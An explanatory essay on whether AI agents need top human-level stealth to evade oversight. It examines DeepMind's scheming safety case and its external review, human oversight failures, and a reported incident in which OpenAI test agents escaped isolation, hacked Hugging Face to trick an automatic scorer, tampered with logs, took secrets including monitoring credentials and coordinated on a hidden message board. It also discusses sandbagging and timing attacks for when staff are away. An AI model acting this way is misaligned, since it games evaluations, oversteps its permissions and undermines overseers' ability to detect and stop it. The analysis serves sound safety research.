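# Why AI agents with human-level skill may still evade human oversight: speed, opportunity and superhuman capability

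## What is a human-level stealth threshold, and what does it assume?

An AI agent is an AI system that writes and runs code, sends messages, changes files, and works through many steps without a person approving each one. Organisations that use agents keep them under oversight, which means that people and automatic checks review an agent's work, raise an alarm when something looks wrong, and stop the agent if necessary. A human-level stealth threshold is the claim that an agent cannot get past this oversight and cause severe harm in secret unless it can hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans could.

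In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an argument centred on a human-level stealth threshold. They wanted to show that their model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by working covertly against its developers. Developers can also use such a threshold for other models, to decide how long they can rely on tests of a model's abilities alone and when they need some other protection.

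The underlying worry is misalignment, which *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines as a difference between an AI system's objectives and the ones its developers intended. If a misaligned agent cannot hide what it is doing, its owners can probably notice and correct it. This is harder if the agent is scheming, which means it knowingly and covertly pursues a goal its developers did not intend. A scheming agent behaves well when observed and acts on its goal when detection is unlikely or the gain is worth the risk.

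Two abilities come up throughout the debate. Stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and avoid being caught by it. Situational awareness is a model's ability to learn about itself and its circumstances and use that knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to evade oversight among the capabilities that could lead to loss of control. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Experts differ greatly on how likely this is, according to the report.

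### Safety cases, inability arguments and defeaters

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Fields such as aviation, carmaking and healthcare now use it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, break a safety case into four parts: an argument, the evidence for it, an objective (that the system is safe enough, not just that it passed a standard test), and a scope (the conditions under which the argument is valid). Scope matters here because a threshold that depends on oversight holds only where the oversight exists.

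There are several ways to argue that an AI system is safe. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish an inability argument (the system lacks the ability to cause the harm) from a control argument (it has the ability, but safeguards prevent the harm) and a trustworthiness argument (it has the ability, but people can trust it not to use it). For scheming in particular, Balesni and colleagues split the risk into three factors:

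P(unacceptable outcome from scheming) = P(the system can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(the outcome follows, given that it will scheme)

An inability argument shows either that the system cannot scheme (the first factor) or that a scheming system would be too weak to do much damage (the last). This appeals to developers because they don't have to prove anything about the middle factor, which concerns the model's goals. Balesni and colleagues considered that factor too poorly understood to support a safety case, and observed in 2024 that developers were relying mainly on inability arguments.

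The drawback is that the developer has to prove the model lacks the relevant abilities. The tests must cover all of those abilities, resemble real use closely enough to predict it, and draw out the model's best performance, even if the model is deliberately underperforming (known as sandbagging). Feakins and colleagues argue more generally that safety cases for advanced AI rely too heavily on the developer having looked for problems at the end and found none. Engineers, by contrast, consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and test flights are one step among many.

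Reviewers of safety cases look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that undermine a step in the argument if nobody answers them. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is "unless there is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up". The drone may still fly safely, but its makers need to find evidence about higher altitudes, restrict the claim to low ones, or estimate the remaining risk and say why they accept it.

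### The argument, step by step

Google DeepMind's argument contains some premises that its authors spelled out and some that they left implicit. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, drew the implicit ones out. In order, the argument runs like this:

1. Default oversight, meaning the checks an organisation already applies to its staff, such as code review and security monitoring, stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm.
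2. Developers will oversee AI agents at least as well as they oversee their staff.
3. Agents resemble humans in the ways that matter for oversight.
4. So an agent would need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm covertly. It would also need basic situational awareness, because without some grasp of its position it could not choose a workable plan.
5. The tested models lacked these abilities.
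6. So those models could not cause severe harm through scheming, even if they were misaligned.

The threshold is the claim that a model can cause severe harm by scheming only if it has both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. If testing establishes that the model lacks either one, it follows that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett and colleagues thought this too lenient and recommended that the developer show that the model lacks both, because a stealthy model might be given the knowledge it lacks in its instructions, and a model with good situational awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their checks.

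The argument sets the threshold before it turns to the tests, and bases it on a premise about people. If ordinary checks catch everyone except the most skilled, then anyone who wants to get through must be as skilled as they are. In their diagram of the argument, the developers state the premise more strongly, claiming that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm at all. Taken literally, that would put the threshold above every human. The threshold is *top human-level* because a few people could get through, so the version with that exception is the one to use.

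The threshold also depends on the checks a model faces, not only on the model, because weaker checks take less stealth to evade. Google DeepMind's researchers said they expected the threshold to hold as long as default oversight applies about as well to AI systems as to people. This condition makes theirs an unusual inability argument. Balesni and colleagues use the term for things a system could not do even if no human tried to prevent them, whereas here the inability depends on humans trying. The reviewers noticed this on their first reading and wondered whether it was really a control argument.

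Whether a an argument is labelled an inability argument or a control argument affects what counts as evidence for it. A developer supports an inability argument by testing the model, and a control argument by testing the safeguards, preferably by having capable people try to subvert them. Google DeepMind tested the model and took the safeguards as given.

"Severe harm" is also a loose term, and the developers did not define it in the safety case. In other work, the company described severe harms as incidents that would significantly harm humanity, and left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers used a working definition of a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The definition matters because ordinary checks may be quite good at stopping an employee from taking over a company but much less good at stopping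 one from costing it a billion dollars, so the first premise could be true for one harm and false for the other.

### What the 2025 tests found

To support the claim that models lacked the two abilities, Google DeepMind built five stealth challenges and eleven situational-awareness challenges. In each stealth challenge, the model had an ordinary task and an illicit side task to complete without getting caught. In one, it worked as a personal assistant and had to make the user miss an important meeting. People also attempted the challenges to provide a baseline, and a model passed if it performed better than the top 50% of the human baselines. The situational-awareness challenges tested whether a model understood the setting it was running in, and whether it would change its own configuration to get around a limit without being told to.

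The tests covered models available in May 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The most capable passed 2 of the 5 stealth challenges and 2 of the 11 situational awareness challenges, and six of those 11 were never solved by any model. In the stealth challenges, models could manage simple one-step concealment and nudge a person towards a bad hiring decision, but they struggled with anything that needed a long plan. When acting as the personal assistant, they often started the side task but almost never finished it, while humans got much further. The researchers were confident that these models could not cause severe harm through scheming in real use, but said this conclusion would need reassessing as models improved or as deployments departed from the oversight they had assumed.

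These results are for models that developers have long since replaced. Google has since added a lower "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A newer study, *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026), found no unprompted scheming by Gemini models in a real internal setting. This finding is about what the models are inclined to do, and it leaves open how well they could hide scheming.

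A model passes the test by beating the better half of a group of testers. This is presumably easier than matching the most skilled humans alive, so a model that fails ought to be well short of the threshold. But the developers acknowledged that their human baselines were few and noisy, which makes them a poor basis for estimating how far a model is from the most skilled humans.

### The external review

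In April 2026, six people outside Google DeepMind published the review that the steps above draw on. They worked on it through Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, each for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and testing AI systems, though for some it was their first work on safety cases. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

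Their method was Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, designed partly as a remedy for confirmation bias. People who build a safety case want the system to pass, and tend to read the evidence that way. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore make the search for defeaters a required and documented part of the case, and recommend writing counter-cases, which argue for the opposite of the main claim. The goal is a case in which no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. (Bloomfield was also one of the review's authors.)

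The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. They first read the safety case separately, to avoid groupthink. They then checked its logic claim by claim, modelled the system and the people around it, traced how an agent could cause severe harm, weighed the test results, and developed three counter-cases.

They also judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision, though they admitted that they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as research. If it was research, some of their complaints are weaker, since few research papers include a hazard log or a target for acceptable risk. Their main finding about the threshold applies either way, because it concerns whether there is evidence for a premise.

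They asked how much more likely the test results would be if the developers' claim were true than if it were false. This is the ratio P(E | C) / P(E | not C), where C is the claim and E the evidence. They gave their verdicts in words rather than numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged the stealth results to be moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked robust top human-level stealth on those particular tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the kind of stealth that would matter in real use. The situational awareness results received the same verdicts.

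Several things weakened the verdict. Only two of the five stealth challenges gave the claim meaningful support, and two others were weak evidence against it. In one of those two, which tested influencing decisions, models swayed people without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness challenges were variations on a single pattern. Nobody had ruled out sandbagging. The tests also mainly examined the model by itself, whereas a deployed agent has tools, memory and detailed instructions, which may provide some of the knowledge and cover that a scheming agent would need.

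A more basic problem concerns the threshold itself, rather than whether a given model falls below it. The developers had labelled their support for the premise about human oversight "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither. The nearest thing was a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees has historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company. Barrett and colleagues called this "an intuitive analogy" and held that none of its three premises had been established: that ordinary oversight has stopped severe harm by insiders, that agents will get at least as much oversight, and that agents are similar enough to people for the comparison to work. They cited well-known corporate failures against the first premise. Doubts that the developers had listed themselves already weakened the other two.

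The evidence for the other half of the threshold was no better. The developers cited expert consensus that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers found that the cited works supported the idea that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety, but that none established a basic level as the minimum for severe harm.

The analogy could still be correct, and the reviewers allowed that it was a plausible starting point. But the threshold needs all three premises to be true, so doubts about each one compound. In the 2025 study of confidence in safety cases, Barrett and colleagues worked through a fragment with seven components and found that each had to be 99.3% certain for the whole to reach 95%. If the three premises here were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be about 73%. That figure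 doesn't include any uncertainty from testing a model.

According to the review, the developers had themselves noted three defeaters that bear directly on the step from humans to agents:

- A model may act faster than humans, and so avoid oversight.
- Agents may have more opportunities to cause harm than humans do, and so need less stealth.
- A model may have a superhuman ability in some other field, such as coding or cybersecurity, that lets it cause harm without triggering oversight.

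None of these requires the agent to be better at hiding than a skilled person. The developers called their defeaters important but still expected the safety case to hold in the near future. They didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable.

The reviewers recommended that the developer either lower the stealth threshold from top human level or strengthen its claim about the oversight of AI agents. They made this recommendation for the doubts about speed and opportunities, but made none for the doubt about superhuman ability.

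## Does ordinary oversight stop skilled humans?

Several well-documented cases are relevant to the premise that ordinary checks stop all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. The important detail in each case is how much stealth the harm required.

### Severe harm without stealth

The reviewers' main counter-example, the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, involved no stealth. CrowdStrike is a security company whose Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC that day, it sent out a small update to the data Falcon uses to recognise attacks, and Windows computers that received it crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update had by then affected about 8.5 million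 devices, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. Barrett and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone, which is above their $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

The cause was a mismatch between two parts of the software. One part expected 21 pieces of input and the other supplied 20, so any update that used the 21st would make Falcon read memory that it shouldn't, and bring down the machine. CrowdStrike had several checks that might have caught this. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why each one missed it:

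- The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all of which accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never looked it up.
- A stress test in March 2024 also accepted any value, and the software passed.
- A validator, which is a program that checks each update before release, assumed that Falcon would receive all 21 inputs.
- Four earlier updates of the same kind had worked, but none of them used the 21st input.
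- CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. It did not do this for data updates.

None of the first four checks made the software read the 21st input, so passing all four was hardly better evidence than passing one. Staged release would have limited the damage whatever the fault was, and CrowdStrike has since introduced it for data updates.

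Barrett and colleagues conclude that the harm required only "access to a privileged operational pathway" and a failure of ordinary controls, and nothing close to top human stealth. They draw the same lesson from Knight Capital, a trading firm that suffered heavy losses from a faulty software release in 2012. These cases refute the stronger wording of the premise in the developers' diagram. They are weaker evidence against the version that excepts the most skilled people, because that version concerns deliberate harm. Companies release so many updates that one will eventually hit a gap in the checks by accident. A saboteur has to find the gap in advance, and then escape detection in an investigation like CrowdStrike's, whose full analysis, published 18 days after the crash, identified the single input at fault.

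But sabotage can look like an accident. Suppose an employee had noticed the mismatch in the spring, kept quiet, and released the same update in July. The same checks would have passed it, and investigators would have found the same series of ordinary mistakes. The employee would have needed to know about the flaw and have a job that let them exploit it, but they wouldn't have had to forge anything or hide anything except their intention. Even if the investigators had worked out who was responsible, the computers would already have crashed.

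The reply is strong for harms like outages, which a single change can cause. It is weaker for anything that takes months of work, such as taking over a company, because a long run of convenient accidents would look suspicious. The reply also depends on there being a flaw to find. The reviewers did not need to settle this, since they were arguing that the developers had not justified the premise, not that severe harm would happen.

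### Severe harm that someone concealed

A better test is a case where someone deliberately deceived the people checking on them. Jérôme Kerviel traded for the French bank Société Générale on a desk limited to €125 million of market risk. From 2005 he secretly bet on whether markets would rise or fall, at first on a small scale. By 18 January 2008 his bets had reached €49 billion. The bank discovered them that weekend and sold them off over the next three days. Its overall loss was €4.9 billion.

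Barrett and colleagues list the Kerviel case among those that did not involve covert behaviour at the level of top humans, but Société Générale's own inspectors describe a great deal of covert behaviour in *Mission Green* (2008). They found that Kerviel had entered 947 fictitious trades to make his real positions look balanced, then cancelled them before anyone asked the other party to confirm them. He also forged emails on seven occasions. The inspectors suspected that an assistant whose job included basic checks on his trading had helped him, but they couldn't question the assistant and left the matter to the courts.

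Kerviel may not have needed exceptional skill for any of this. The inspectors counted 74 alerts about his trades from the bank's control departments, 39 of them directly linked to the fraud. The control staff nearly always followed their procedures. They asked for an explanation, Kerviel gave a false one or cancelled the trade, and they closed the alert. The procedures did not tell them to verify what he said or inform their managers, so they mostly did neither. The bank also lacked some obvious checks, such as checks on cancelled trades and on positions with a very large face value.

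Kerviel's managers also missed the fraud. His direct supervisor resigned in January 2007, and the bank took two and a half months to appoint a replacement, during which Kerviel approved his own results for March. The new supervisor had no background in trading and never consulted the database of the day's trades, which, according to Société Générale, would have exposed the fraud. More senior managers heard about accounting anomalies in April and May 2007 and did not react. In November the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote twice to ask about Kerviel's trading, and the bank replied with his explanations. The bank finally discovered the fraud through a routine calculation of how much capital it had to hold against the risk that its trading partners would default.

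Société Générale had an interest in making the fraud look clever and its controls look sound, but outsiders were harsher. Christian Noyer, governor of the Bank of France, told French senators that none of the bank's controls seemed to have worked as they should, Accountancy Age reported in *Bank of France governor slams SocGen's controls*. He added that nobody had properly followed up the ones that did work, and the bank's inspectors largely agreed with him on this point.

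So Kerviel could not avoid setting off alarms, but each time he gave a plausible answer to people who did not check it. Plenty of people have that skill, and it probably would not have been enough against a supervisor who looked at the trades. The case therefore counts against the premise more heavily than CrowdStrike does. Kerviel wasn't trying to hurt the bank, though. He was €1.5 billion ahead at the end of 2007 and had asked for a €600,000 bonus, according to the interim findings attached to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008). But controls that let a trader build up a €49 billion position would have let him do so whatever his motive was.

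The XZ Utils backdoor shows what a more skilled deceiver can do. XZ Utils is a free data-compression package that many Linux systems use. Someone calling themselves "Jia Tan" obtained maintainer-level access, the kind held by the people who look after the project's code, and used it to insert a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. LWN, a Linux news site, reported in *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* that the code had reached some test versions of Linux and one system in general use. According to Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor*, it was weeks away from reaching Debian and Red Hat, two of the main Linux systems.

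Nobody on the xz project caught the backdoor. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, was measuring the performance of something else when he noticed that logins were using too much processor time. He remembered an odd error from a test a few weeks before, looked further, and disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. He wrote in a comment under LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024) that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences".

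This case partly fits the premise, because the person who got past the checks was apparently among the most skilled. The head of the Open Source Security Foundation called the work "incredibly sophisticated" in The Star's *Why a near-miss cyberattack put US officials and the tech industry on edge* (2024). A volunteer project also has weaker oversight than a company, which at least knows who its employees are. But oversight doesn't deserve credit for the outcome. If Freund had been less curious, the backdoor would probably have spread much further, and nobody knows how many similar attempts have gone unnoticed because no one like him came across them.

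### How long dishonest employees go undetected

Individual cases can't show how well ordinary oversight works in general. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly asks its members for cases of employees defrauding their employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected. A third were detected within six months, and 5 per cent lasted more than five years.

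Tips were the most common way frauds came to light, at 43 per cent of cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audit found 15 per cent and management review 13 per cent. No other method, including automated monitoring, accounted for more than 5 per cent. Ordinary oversight, at least against fraud, seems to depend heavily on people noticing something wrong and deciding to report it.

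Most of these people were presumably not expert deceivers, yet about half of their frauds lasted a year or more. The sample includes only discovered frauds, so it can't be used to estimate what share of frauds organisations catch. Including undiscovered frauds would probably increase the median duration.

On the other hand, the harm was usually small. The median loss was $104,000, about a ten-thousandth of the reviewers' cutoff for severe harm, and three quarters of the cases cost $600,000 or less. Defenders of the premise can argue that the checks would have caught anything much bigger, but most thieves may also want only modest sums or be unable to reach larger ones. The figures give some support to the explanation about reach, since ordinary employees caused a median loss of $50,000 over 8 months, while owners and executives caused one of $475,000 over 23 months. Senior people can approve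 more than their staff and fewer people question them, but they are not obviously better liars. A threshold based only on stealth leaves out these advantages, and an organisation can give an AI agent a great deal of access without the agent having to earn it.

The premise still supports a limited conclusion about large, long-running schemes. Ordinary oversight makes these difficult because each step gives somebody another chance to ask a question that the schemer must answer. An agent that is bad at concealment would probably fail at a plan like Kerviel's in an organisation that followed up its alerts. This falls well short of showing that the agent would need to match the most skilled humans to succeed. The premise supports very little about harm that someone with the necessary access can do with a single change.

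### Deterrence, reputation and law

There is another difficulty with reading the strength of the checks from the human record. Severe sabotage by employees is rare, but this could be because the checks stop it or because hardly anyone tries. If a share *p* of employees attempt severe harm and a share *q* of attempts succeed, the rate of incidents is *p* × *q*, and the record reveals only the product. Suppose that one employee in 10 million tries and always succeeds. The result is the same as if one in 10,000 tries and the checks stop 99.9 per cent of them:

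1/10,000,000 × 1 = 1/10,000 × 1/1,000

An inability argument starts from the assumption that the model is misaligned, so it needs a separate estimate of *q*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. A low rate of human sabotage is evidence of a low *q* only if a fair number of people have tried.

Most employees don't want to ruin their employer, and those who are tempted have a lot to lose. In the cases that ACFE collected, employers dismissed 68 per cent of the perpetrators. They referred 54 per cent of cases to the police, and 72 per cent of those referrals led to a conviction, or about two in five of all cases. ACFE suggests that active efforts to detect fraud may also deter it, because employees expect to be caught. Its figures don't measure how many people are deterred, because they cover only frauds that were committed.

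Much of this does not carry over to an AI agent. A court can't imprison a model, and although holding the company responsible gives it a reason to oversee its agents, that gives the agents no obvious reason to behave. An agent also has no salary or career to lose. The closest equivalent to dismissal is being shut down or retrained by the developer, and whether that deters an agent depends on its goals. A scheming agent with a long-term goal would have something to lose, so the risk of detection could hold it back. But it might wait for a better opportunity, or act sooner if it expected the developer to replace it anyway.

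Reputation could restrain agents more than people in one way. A developer that catches one copy of a model committing sabotage can withdraw every copy, whereas a company that catches one dishonest accountant does not dismiss all the others. The threat of withdrawal deters an agent only if it cares what happens to the other copies. A good reputation can also weaken oversight, as it did when the XZ project gave an intruder a maintainer's powers. Barrett and colleagues expect that as people come to trust AI agents, they will examine the agents' work less closely.

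People also give off warning signs without meaning to. ACFE found that 84 per cent of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. Kerviel, for example, would not take holidays, and one of his managers raised this with him four times. An agent has no holidays or private life, so colleagues can't notice signs like these. Its owner can keep a much fuller record of what it does than any employer has of its staff, but that record can replace watchful colleagues only if someone has time to go through it.

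## Can an agent do harm before anyone can react?

Harm continues until somebody intervenes, not just until somebody notices the saboteur, as the premise about human oversight implies. A fast agent can do a great deal in that time, so even someone who reads the record carefully may find the problem too late. Google DeepMind's researchers listed this problem as a defeater for their own safety case. Speed could let an agent take more actions before anyone stops it and fit more thinking between the actions that people see.

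### Rate and response delay

The response delay is the time between a harmful action and the moment someone stops the agent. It has three parts: noticing that something is wrong, deciding what to do, and intervening. If the agent does harm at a steady rate, then

harm before the stop = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to intervene)

Suppose the delay before anyone can react is ten minutes. An agent that takes one harmful action an hour will most likely take none in that time (the expected number is one sixth), while an agent that takes one a second will take 600. This difference can arise even if the two agents are equally bad at hiding and the same people are watching them.

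Stealth mainly affects how long overseers take to notice an agent. They never notice a perfectly stealthy agent, so it can continue indefinitely. They may notice a clumsy one at once, but they still need time to decide and intervene, and the agent doesn't need to hide if it can finish within that time. An agent that does harm at a rate *r* reaches a severe amount of harm, *H*, in time *H* / *r*, so overseers have that long to stop it. If they need longer even when the agent doesn't try to hide, the human-level stealth threshold fails for that kind of harm.

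The time an employer takes to decide on a response rarely matters much when an employee is dishonest. The median fraud in the fraud examiners' survey lasted a year, so another week of deciding would add about 2 per cent to the time before the employer acted. With a fast agent, that week could be nearly all of the time between the start of the harm and the response.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

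The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, describes a fast failure at the trading firm Knight Capital in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). In late July 2012, Knight was putting new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician missed one. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened on 1 August, orders meant for the new code triggered the old code, which kept trading without registering that it had already filled the orders.

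In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with around $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

If Knight had stopped the system after five minutes, it would have lost about $51 million, assuming that losses built up at a constant rate. The loss might have been even smaller, because losses probably built up more slowly at first. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began to malfunction too.

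Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account as soon as trading began, so hardly any of the 45 minutes passed before someone noticed a problem. The account had a $2 million limit, which the positions would have passed within about a second if they grew evenly. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit either, and it lagged when trading was heavy. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

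Most of the delay came from deciding what to do and then intervening. Knight had no procedure for an incident like this, so its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. The SEC said the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Barrett and colleagues cite Knight as a case of severe harm, although it lost less than half of their $1 billion cutoff. At about $10 million a minute, Knight would have taken about 98 minutes to lose that much. An agent that lost money ten times as fast would give its overseers less than ten minutes to stop it before losses reached $1 billion. Knight's staff needed 45 minutes, even though the problem was plainly visible.

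The system that malfunctioned at Knight was an ordinary program, and employees can write fast programs too. Any human record of sabotage therefore already includes people who had access to software that could make 1,500 trades a second, which is a good reason not to treat an AI agent's speed of execution as new. But when an ordinary program meets an obstacle its author didn't provide for, it fails, or carries on regardless as Knight's did, until a person works out what to change. An agent can work that out itself, so it can keep adapting at a speed previously possible only for fixed routines.

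### More thinking between actions

Suppose an agent plans as well as a person per hour of thought but reasons ten times as fast. In an hour, it can consider more plans than the person could, look for ways each might fail, and prepare answers to questions an overseer might ask. If it has to reply to an auditor within a minute, it has the equivalent of ten minutes to think. The auditor sees only the reply, so the agent seems more skilled than it is.

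This makes "top human-level" ambiguous. An agent could do worse than the most skilled humans when both have unlimited time, but better when both have an hour. The second comparison is closer to real oversight, where alerts and questions arrive at a human pace. A test with no time limit could therefore place an agent below the threshold even though it would be above it in use.

After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this took hours, where such work would usually take days. That suggests the agents were roughly ten times as fast, but it is one company's impression of one task. The comparison also doesn't separate faster reasoning from the effect of running several agents at once, and machines are unusually well suited to going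 through logs.

Extra thinking time also has diminishing returns. An agent can't work out by reasoning alone whether anyone reads a particular alert. It has to look, or try something and wait to see what happens, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait. Extra thinking time helps most when an agent already knows a lot about the oversight it is under, so situational awareness is more valuable to a fast agent than to a slow one.

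### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. They got out, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to. An unreleased research model did most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The agents were trying to get a good score on the test. The independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request and found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate.

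Most of the times below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and its shorter companion, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the alert of 27 June.

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note on what becomes an improvised message board |
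| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July, 00:06 | After OpenAI's repairs, agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
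| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises another alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that connects its agents to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

The length of the delay depends on where it starts. About eight and a half days passed between the first internal data and the first stopped runs, and OpenAI did not notice for nearly all of that time. Hugging Face was quicker. On Thursday 16 July it disclosed that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", without giving the day or hour, so detection took about five days at most. But Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and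 probed the site as early as May, which would make the delay around two months.

One OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May, and also saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. Staff who investigated the alert of 27 June traced it to the message board and decided that the test could go on. A week later the agents generated so much activity that they brought down an internal service. The staff who led the repairs did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so they fixed the service and the tests resumed. It took 22 days from the June alert until any runs were stopped, and better detection alone would not have shortened that delay.

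The agents were not especially fast for software. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the busiest day had 7,677, or roughly five a minute. Knight's system made more than 7,677 trades in six seconds. Most of the agents' actions also failed, and a Hugging Face employee quoted by Forlini in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) said that the agent ran every destructive command to the cloud service only as a simulation. The count of actions therefore greatly overstates the rate of harm. Hugging Face attributed the agents' advantage to how many routes they could try and how quickly they could replace a failed one, which has more to do with thinking time than with raw speed.

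OpenAI's findings also suggest that the amount of reasoning played a part. The agents mainly responsible had used an exceptionally large amount of it, and some agents tried riskier strategies as they reasoned more. These findings concern the amount of reasoning, not its speed, but a fast agent can do that much reasoning in a few days.

The breach also shows why a constant rate and a fixed delay are both simplifications. METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack, a few at first and then more as discoveries spread. If the rate of harm rises steadily from zero, the total grows with the square of the delay:

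harm before the stop = ½ × (increase in rate per hour) × (delay in hours)²

Doubling the delay then quadruples the harm. The delay also depends on the day of the week. About two thirds of the 17,600 actions fell on a Saturday or Sunday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day. The agents may have got in on a Saturday by chance, but an agent that knew when staff were away could choose to act then.

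Events on 19 July come closest to the simple formula, because OpenAI had an alert while the agents were still at work. Staff took about five and a half hours to start stopping the runs. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from OpenAI's own systems. Two hours after that, one agent created an administrator account for itself. Some of the secrets were credentials for the monitoring tool OpenAI used to detect this kind of activity. An agent that used them to interfere with monitoring could delay the response further.

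OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the alert on 19 July had counted as one of the most severe, this rule would have called for a pause by about 12:33, well before the agents read the secrets. Half an hour is a short time for an intrusion that takes five actions a minute, but at the rate Knight lost money, it would be long enough for losses of about $300 million.

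None of this required the stealth of the most skilled humans. The agents tampered with records of their own actions, but they did it to fool the scorer, and they discussed the deception openly in their written reasoning. OpenAI had monitors that read such reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, though it made that estimate knowing what had happened. The breach is therefore evidence about speed, but it is at least as much evidence against the premise that developers oversee agents as well as they oversee staff. It was also far from severe harm in the reviewers' sense. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, which is serious for the company, but no account so far puts the damage anywhere near a billion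 dollars.

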